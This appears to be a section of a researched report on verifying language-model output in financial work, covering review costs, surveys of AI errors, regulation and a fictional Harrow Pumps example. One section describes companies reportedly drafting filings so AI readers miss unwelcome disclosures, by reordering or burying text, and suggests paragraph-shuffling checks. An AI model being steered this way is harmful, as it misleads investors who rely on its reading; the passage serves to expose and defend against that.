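People check most model answers far less thoroughly than they could with an edited copy of the filing. In ordinary work, a figure passes from one document to the next, and the people who use it later may not know that a model produced it.

Suppose a bank analyst asks a model for Harrow Pumps' total long-term debt and gets $412.6 million instead of $450.0 million. The analyst, who has the filing open, divides that figure by operating income of $150 million and writes a ratio of 2.75 in a credit memo. A senior colleague finds the ratio plausible without opening the filing and passes the memo to the credit committee, which approves a loan without opening the filing either.

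The person who checks a figure and the person who answers for it are often different:

| User | Who normally checks | Who answers for an error |
|---|---|---|
| Private investor | The investor | The investor, who bears the loss |
| Brokerage firm | The author's supervisor | The firm and its supervisors |
| Bank | Credit officers and model-testing staff | Management and the board |
| Auditor | Senior members of the audit team | The audit firm and the partner in charge |
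| Company filing a report | Finance staff and the audit committee | The company, and the executives who certify the report |

The last column doesn't list the model's developer. A firm might recover money from a supplier under a contract, but buying a tool doesn't transfer the firm's own duties. FINRA stressed in a notice on generative AI that its rules apply whether a firm builds a tool or buys one, according to InvestmentNews' *Follow the rules, ask questions when using gen AI, Finra tells firms*.

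### What checking costs

Checking a model-written memo can cost much more than producing it. The memos in Luo and colleagues' study cost between 4 cents and $1.50 each and contained about fifty claims. If a reviewer needs one minute per claim and costs $120 an hour, a full check costs $100. Using the model may still save money if writing the memo by hand would take four hours, which would cost $480 at the same rate.

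Checking only some of the claims in each memo saves money but can miss most of the errors. About four in ten of the memos had at least one claim that the company's documents contradicted. Suppose 40 of 100 memos each contain exactly one wrong claim out of fifty. A reviewer who checks ten random claims in each memo would miss 32 of the 40 errors on average. A reviewer who checks every claim and notices nine errors in ten would miss four.

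Luo and colleagues cite research showing that professionals mostly check the parts where an AI system signals low confidence. A finished memo usually has no such signal, so the reviewer has to guess where to look. It is probably best to check the figures that could change the decision, even if others are more likely to be wrong.

Finance teams report spending considerable time checking AI output. Bramwell (2026), in *Fact-Checking AI is Taking Up More of CFOs' and Finance Teams' Time*, describes a report by the software company Datarails, which also found that most finance chiefs don't trust AI to produce material ready for the board. In a survey by Macabacus, another software company, 85% of respondents spent at least 30 minutes checking AI-generated models and content before sending them to a client. Neither result shows whether AI saved time overall, because people also check work done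 by hand.

Khatchadourian and Franco argue that the cost of checking cancels out the benefits of automation unless a model's outputs are guaranteed to repeat. Repeatable outputs would save some work, since nobody would have to recheck an answer because a second run changed it. But someone would still have to check the answer the first time, because the model may repeat the same wrong answer on every run.

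### Whether professionals catch the errors

A human check protects a client only if the human notices the mistake. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2023) reports one of the best-known experiments on this question. The participants were 758 consultants from Boston Consulting Group, some of whom were given access to GPT-4, and one of the tasks was close to financial analysis.

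In that task, the consultants had to recommend which of its brands a company should invest in, using a spreadsheet of financial data and notes from interviews with managers. Details in the notes changed what the figures meant, although the spreadsheet seemed sufficient by itself. About 84% of the consultants without AI reached the right answer. Those with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to do so, and a short training session on using the model didn't help.

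Many of the consultants accepted a persuasive wrong answer from the model, even though they had the interview notes and could have corrected it. A similar problem arises when a summary reports sales growth but omits the extra week in the reporting period.

The researchers chose the task because they expected GPT-4 to fail at it, so the result doesn't show how often AI misleads consultants in general. On a set of tasks that suited the model, consultants using GPT-4 worked about 25% faster and produced better work. A current model might solve the brand problem, which would leave people fewer errors to catch but wouldn't show that they had become better at catching them.

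Auditors and credit analysts may be more careful than consultants because checking is a larger part of their job. A firm can test its own reviewers by inserting known errors into a sample of internal memos, sending the memos through the usual review and counting how many errors are corrected. Kensho used planted errors to test models, and the same method works for people.

Seniority may matter too. In the Macabacus survey, 43% of analysts and associates said AI had made them more confident in their models and presentations, compared with 29% of more senior staff. *Most finance firms have sent clients an AI-generated error* (Randall, 2026) suggests that this gap makes errors more likely to go undetected. The gap could equally be a good sign, since a sceptical reviewer is more useful than a trusting one, and it would be worse if senior staff were the more confident group.

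### Surveys of errors that got through

Two surveys published in 2026 asked finance staff whether AI errors had escaped review:

| | Workiva, August 2026 | Macabacus, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the sponsor sells | Software for company reporting | Software for creating and checking financial models and documents |
| Who answered | 847 top executives, within a survey of 2,272 professionals | Users of Macabacus software |
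| What they reported | Internal audits had detected AI errors that reached external audiences or board members | They believed an AI-generated error had reached a client or internal decision-maker in the past year |
| Share | 26% | 62% |

Both sponsors benefit if companies worry about AI errors. Neither survey counted errors or examined documents, so the percentages measure what people believe or remember.

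The headlines also overstate what the survey asked. The title of Workiva's *One in Four Executives Say AI Errors Have Reached External Audiences* (2026) continues with "or Boards", so the 26% may include mistakes that a board member caught in a draft before it left the company. The figure therefore can't be used as an error rate for annual reports. It could also rise because companies' internal auditors had started looking harder for errors.

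*62% of financial services professionals say an AI-generated error has reached a client* (Macabacus, 2026) mentions only clients in its title, but Randall reports that the question also covered internal decision-makers. The respondents came from Macabacus' 75,000 users, and the company's announcement doesn't state how many replied. People who use software for checking documents may be unusually alert to errors.

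Many of the 62% had not actually seen an error. Randall writes that 46% of this group chose the answer "probably, but no one noticed". If so, about 29% of all respondents were guessing and 33% had a firmer reason for saying yes. But the numbers would also fit if 46% of all respondents had chosen that answer. Since another 38% were confident that no error had escaped, only 16% would then have had a firmer reason for saying yes.

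The wording of a survey question can affect how careful finance professionals appear to be about AI output. According to FM magazine's *AI errors and poor data quality fuel investor scrutiny*, 84% of the executives in Workiva's survey were at least somewhat confident in the accuracy of AI output in annual reports without human review, as were 76% of practitioners, who are presumably closer to the work. Yet CFO Dive reports that in a survey for Maximor AI, another software vendor, 97% called human oversight critical for accurate accounting data. The same person could give both answers, since someone can be "somewhat confident" in a draft and still want a person to read it.

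Investors seem more worried. In Workiva's survey of 367 institutional investors, 89% were concerned about AI accuracy in company disclosures, and 47% said they looked for AI errors in them.

### Incidents on the public record

In the best-documented case at a large accounting firm, the Associated Press reported in October 2025 that Deloitte would refund part of the roughly A$440,000 the Australian government had paid for a consulting report. The report cited academic work that didn't exist and contained an invented quotation attributed to a court judgment. A university researcher noticed the errors after publication. Deloitte disclosed in a corrected version that it had used an OpenAI model. *False info, real problems* (Gaetano, 2026) reports that even the world's largest accounting firms have not brought AI's false statements under control.

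Publicly reported errors are probably a poor sample of all the errors models make. Anyone can search for a cited article and find that it doesn't exist, but a debt figure that omits the part due within a year looks ordinary, and the credit memo containing it never becomes public. Invented references may therefore dominate the news even if wrong figures are far more common in financial work.

Errors can also come from the supplier's software. Khatchadourian and Franco describe a fault that Anthropic disclosed in September 2025, in which a wrongly compiled part of Claude's sampling software caused random anomalies in its output. The fault appeared only with certain batch sizes. A firm that had logged its prompts, answers and dates, rather than keeping only finished memos, could have picked out the work it needed to recheck.

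### Filings written for machine readers

In May 2026 Bloomberg Government reported that some companies were drafting filings so that the AI models investors use would be more likely to miss or play down information that executives didn't want to highlight. The article doesn't name any of these companies or describe a filing. Its main evidence is Bradford Levy's class exercise, in which students reorder disclosures.

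The exercise shows that the tactic can work, but not that companies use it. The students also had more freedom than a real company. They could, for example, move section seven to the front of a 10-K, whereas a company has to follow the standard order. But managers can still choose where to put a paragraph within the MD&A or the risk factors, and how much text to put around it.

Earlier research makes the general claim more believable. Cao, Jiang and colleagues, in *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening*, used automated downloads of SEC filings to estimate how many machines read each company's reports. Companies that expected more machine readers produced files that were easier for software to process. After two finance researchers published a list of words that sound negative in a financial context in 2011, these companies also began to avoid the words on that list, but not words that appeared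 only on an older, general list of negative terms.

That contrast is good evidence that companies were responding to the software, because a human reader would react to both kinds of word. A company can defeat a word list by replacing "losses" with a milder word, but a language model will usually understand the replacement. Reordering or burying a disclosure is more likely to work against a model that reads a long filing unevenly.

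In another part of Levy's class, students try to remove the bias that their classmates introduced. As a simple check, investors can shuffle the paragraphs in several copies of a section and see whether the model's assessment changes. They can also ask direct questions, such as whether the company has agreed to any limit on its debt. Direct questions still worked on the longest texts in Liu and Liu's experiment, but they only help investors who think to ask them.

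The law also offers some protection, since US courts have sometimes treated a disclosure as inadequate because the company buried it among less important material. Courts developed that idea with human readers in mind, and it is uncertain how they would apply it to a paragraph that a person could easily find but a model tends to miss.

Reliance on models also affects how long filings should be. SEC Chairman Paul Atkins is considering cuts to disclosures about executive pay and risk factors, and SEC officials argue that the reporting burden discourages companies from going public. Levy argues that AI makes document length less of a problem and that the SEC should think more about how managers might try to bias models' conclusions. Andrew Behar, who leads the shareholder group As You Sow, objects to cutting information just as investors have gained the tools to process it. Both critics assume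 that models can handle the extra text, but models' judgments still get worse as documents get longer. Shorter filings would make bad news harder to hide, provided that the cuts don't remove it.

### Many investors, one mistake

When an analyst misreads a filing, other investors will usually have read it correctly. That protection weakens if they all use the same model.

Suppose 1,000 investors own shares in Harrow, and each has a 5% chance of misreading its 10-K and selling. If their mistakes are independent, about 50 will sell, and the number will almost never exceed 80. Now suppose they all ask the same model the same question and get the same answer. There is a 95% chance that nobody sells by mistake and a 5% chance that all 1,000 do. The average number of mistaken sellers is still 50, but the share price could now collapse over an error that ordinary trading would absorb if investors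 made it independently.

Investors who use different models can still get the same error, either because the models' software skips the same exhibits or because the models tend to make the same mistakes.

However, models often disagree when a task calls for judgment, which makes shared errors less likely. Real investors also ask different questions, assign different roles to the models and have other sources of information. A shared error is therefore more likely to involve a simple figure or a missed clause than an overall judgment of a company.

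Markets can correct such errors, because anyone who reads the filing properly can profit by buying the shares that others are selling. This should work well for Apple, which many analysts follow, and less well for a small company. In Asaad and colleagues' study, a model's assigned role also distorted its reading most for small companies. The errors could therefore be largest for small companies, where fewer people are likely to correct them.

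Shared errors existed long before language models, because many investors buy figures from the same databases. But a database company can correct a wrong entry for all its customers at once, whereas a model's answers are given in separate private conversations and nobody has a list of who received a wrong one.

In a November 2024 report, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators from the largest economies, listed reliance on a few AI suppliers and more closely correlated trading among the ways AI could threaten financial stability. Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026), in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*, reported in October that banking regulators were stepping up efforts to contain AI risks, citing six people familiar with the matter. Both reports concern AI in general, and we can still only reason from examples like the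 one above about how large a price movement a misread filing could cause.

### What US rules require of brokers and companies

US financial rules mostly govern the work, whatever tool a firm uses. FINRA describes its rules as technologically neutral. Rule 3110 requires a brokerage firm to have a supervisory system that is reasonably designed for its business. If the firm uses generative AI in that system, its policies may cover the model's integrity, reliability and accuracy.

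Record-keeping duties are also binding. Global Relay's *FINRA 2026 Oversight Report flags GenAI, recordkeeping, and cybersecurity risks* lists the main ones as SEC Rules 17a-3 and 17a-4, which cover what records a broker must keep, in what format and for how long, and FINRA Rule 4511. None of these rules was written for language models. Whether a firm must keep a particular prompt or draft depends on what it is, and the requirement is clearer for a message to a client than for an analyst's private question about a footnote.

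FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) added a topic on generative AI. FINRA says firms "may want to consider" testing a model's accuracy and reliability before using it and monitoring it afterwards. That may include storing prompts and outputs, tracking which version of the model they used and when, and having people check the output regularly. For agents, FINRA suggests tracking their actions and decisions, because a long series of steps can be hard to trace. Ignoring these suggestions doesn't itself break a rule, but if a wrong figure reaches clients, the firm may find it harder to show that its supervision was reasonable.

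Investment advisers have similar duties under SEC rules, including duties to act in their clients' interest and keep records. In 2023 the SEC proposed rules on conflicts of interest when advisers and brokers use predictive technology, but withdrew them in June 2025. According to the article by Ho mentioned at the start, SEC staff now favour reminders about AI in financial reporting over prescriptive rules.

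A public company is responsible for errors in its 10-K, even if a model produced them. Its top executives must certify the report, and the company must maintain controls over its financial reporting. It must also describe its own use of AI accurately. Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures* reports that the SEC's enforcement chief has lawyers looking for companies that fail to disclose their use of AI properly.

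### Bank guidance that isn't binding

Banks had guidance on "model risk", the danger of relying on a faulty or misused model, long before ChatGPT. In April 2026 three federal regulators replaced their main guidance, which dated from 2011. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced the new version in *Model Risk Management* (2026).

The new guidance covers testing, validation and monitoring, but it excludes generative AI and agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It sets no enforceable standards, and regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. KPMG's *Model Risk Management* explains that regulators will criticise a bank when insufficient risk management is linked to unsafe or unsound practices or to violations of law. Those terms therefore matter more, and in August the OCC (2026) announced a final rule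 on unsafe or unsound practices, issued jointly with another regulator.

In November the OCC (2026) filled part of the gap with a framework for its bank examiners. It uses the term "Super Intelligence" for AI, following an executive order, and applies mainly to generative AI and agents. Its sixteen components, which include human oversight, testing, documentation and suppliers, are illustrative, and examiners are supposed to adapt them to each bank.

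The main principle is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow. In the OCC's example, a simple agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts. But a bank that classifies its tools only by what they can do directly may underestimate the risk from those whose output people tend to copy. Judged by the OCC's example, a model that summarises 10-Ks for a credit analyst would probably rank as fairly low-risk, yet the Harrow memo also began as an internal draft, and its wrong ratio reached the committee that approved the loan.

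The OCC prepared the framework itself with help from AI, and had a person review, edit and approve it.

Regulators had begun to ask about AI in routine examinations before the framework appeared, as *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported in June. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) describes the questions, documents and risk tiers that their umbrella group published in September. Most banks get their models from other companies, so the federal regulators' proposed guidance on outside suppliers also matters. The guidance isn't final, and in November the regulators gave the public more time to comment on it (Federal Reserve Board, *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance*, 2026).

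The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending and gives rejected applicants a right to know why they were rejected. A company with more than $1 million in annual revenue, such as Harrow, generally has to ask for the reasons. The bank must then give specific ones, which is difficult if an analyst relied on a model's explanation that didn't reflect how the model reached its answer.

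### Auditors, the UK and the EU

An auditor may use a model to read contracts or compare disclosures, but the model's answer isn't enough to support an audit opinion. In the United States, auditors of public companies must follow the standards of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which require sufficient and appropriate evidence, supervision of the people who do the work, and a written record that an experienced auditor with no connection to the audit could follow. Audit firms must keep that record for seven years.

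The PCAOB updated its standards in 2024 for audits that use software to analyse electronic information. Auditors must, among other things, evaluate whether the electronic information a company supplies is reliable. These changes concern technology in general and don't set an accuracy threshold for language models. For Harrow's debt, the auditor would need the balance sheet, the loan contracts and probably confirmation from the lenders. A quotation from a model could help the auditor find the right page but couldn't replace any of this evidence.

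The UK's Financial Reporting Council published guidance on AI in audits in June 2025, including how auditors might document the tools. It doesn't create new requirements. A review published at the same time found that the largest audit firms weren't formally monitoring how automated tools affected audit quality. Without that monitoring, neither the firms nor the regulator can tell whether the tools have made audits better.

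UK banks face somewhat broader expectations than American ones. Since May 2024, the Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, has applied model risk principles to banks that use their own models to calculate capital. The principles also cover AI models.

The EU's AI Act is binding law, but its strictest financial provisions don't cover most work on company filings. The Act classifies a system as high-risk if it assesses the creditworthiness of individuals or sets prices for their life or health insurance. Assessing a company such as Harrow doesn't make a system high-risk. A high-risk system must keep logs, allow human oversight and achieve appropriate accuracy. Its design must also help the people overseeing it stay aware of their tendency to rely too much on its output. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed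 delaying them until as late as December 2027.

Firms that use AI for investment services in the EU remain subject to ordinary financial law. In guidance published in May 2024, the European Securities and Markets Authority reminded them that this law requires them to act in their clients' best interests and makes management responsible for decisions, including those that involve AI.

### Whether outputs must be identical

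Khatchadourian and Franco label the least repeatable model in their test "non-compliant" and write that regulators demand proof that repeated runs produce identical outputs. None of the binding rules described above requires such proof.

The regulatory phrases they quote are also weaker than their claim. They attribute "consistent and traceable decision-making" to the Financial Stability Board and "proper documentation of AI system outcomes" to the US regulator of futures markets. A bank could satisfy both with answers that differ in wording, as long as the decisions are consistent and the records are complete. The AI Act comes closest to a rule on consistency, since it requires high-risk systems to maintain their accuracy consistently throughout their lifetime. A system could meet that requirement even if its wording varied between runs.

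FINRA's suggestions amount to documenting, testing and supervising the use of models. For most purposes this is also more practical than relying on exact repetition, since a firm may need to explain a decision years after the supplier has withdrawn the model. The firm can still consult saved copies of the prompt, the filing and the answer. Even with a perfectly repeatable model, it would need a record of the prompt to reproduce the answer.

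Consistent output still has some value as evidence. If a bank rejects one borrower and approves another with the same finances, it has to explain why, and variation in the model's answers is a poor explanation. Khatchadourian and Franco are right that low temperatures and fixed search rules help to prevent such variation. Their logs also record which version of each document the model read, which is useful because companies sometimes amend their filings.

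Their 5% tolerance for differences between figures deserves more caution. They link it to what accountants consider material, meaning important enough to affect a reader's decision. But in a 1999 bulletin, SEC staff warned against relying on a percentage alone, partly because a small error can hide a broken loan condition. Suppose Harrow's lenders cap its debt at 2.95 times operating income, and the true ratio is 3.0, which breaks the condition. A model that reports debt of $435 million is only 3.3% too low, within the tolerance, but the resulting ratio of 2.9 makes Harrow appear to comply.

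### The case for use and the case for restraint

Speed is the benefit financial firms report most readily. Corey Hammill of AlphaSense told Bloomberg Government that investors used to search filings one keyword at a time, but can now ask, for example, whether Tesla has changed its accounting policies in recent years and get an answer with citations. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* (2026) found that more than 80% of financial firms were adopting AI to some extent, and that the effects so far were mainly gains in efficiency.

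Coverage may be an even better argument for using models. Few investors will read every loan contract attached to a 10-K, and nobody will read thousands of them by hand for a single study. A model's imperfect reading can be much better than none. In Kensho's test, GPT-5 found genuine errors in published documents that their authors and reviewers had missed.

Human reviewers get tired, disagree with each other and make mistakes with units and reporting periods. Even without time pressure, the people in the early version of Spörer's test got about one question in six wrong. A fair comparison sets the model, with the review its output is likely to get, against the people who would otherwise do the work.

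There is much better evidence that models can find facts quickly than that they can make profitable investment decisions. In Wang's trading test, no agent reliably beat a rule of buying before every earnings announcement. Doug Clinton of Deepwater Asset Management went well beyond this evidence when he told Bloomberg Government that some models can already make better investment decisions than the average professional manager.

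The kinds of errors models make are as much a reason for restraint as the number of errors. A wrong claim looks like a right one, a summary can change a verdict without stating anything false, and people may follow a persuasive mistake even with the contrary evidence in front of them. Busy staff also cut checking first. In the Macabacus survey, 36% of people who used AI daily or weekly worked at firms with no guardrails, and only 23% of firms had a full set of approved tools, accuracy checks and structured reviews.

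When Macabacus asked what would give people more confidence, 27% chose a full record of what the AI had changed, another 27% chose mandatory human review and 25% chose automatic checks. Only 5% thought a list of approved tools would be enough. An automatic check can catch a ratio that doesn't match its inputs, and a record can show where a figure came from. But if a model has left out Harrow's current debt, someone still needs to check the balance sheet and find the line it missed.
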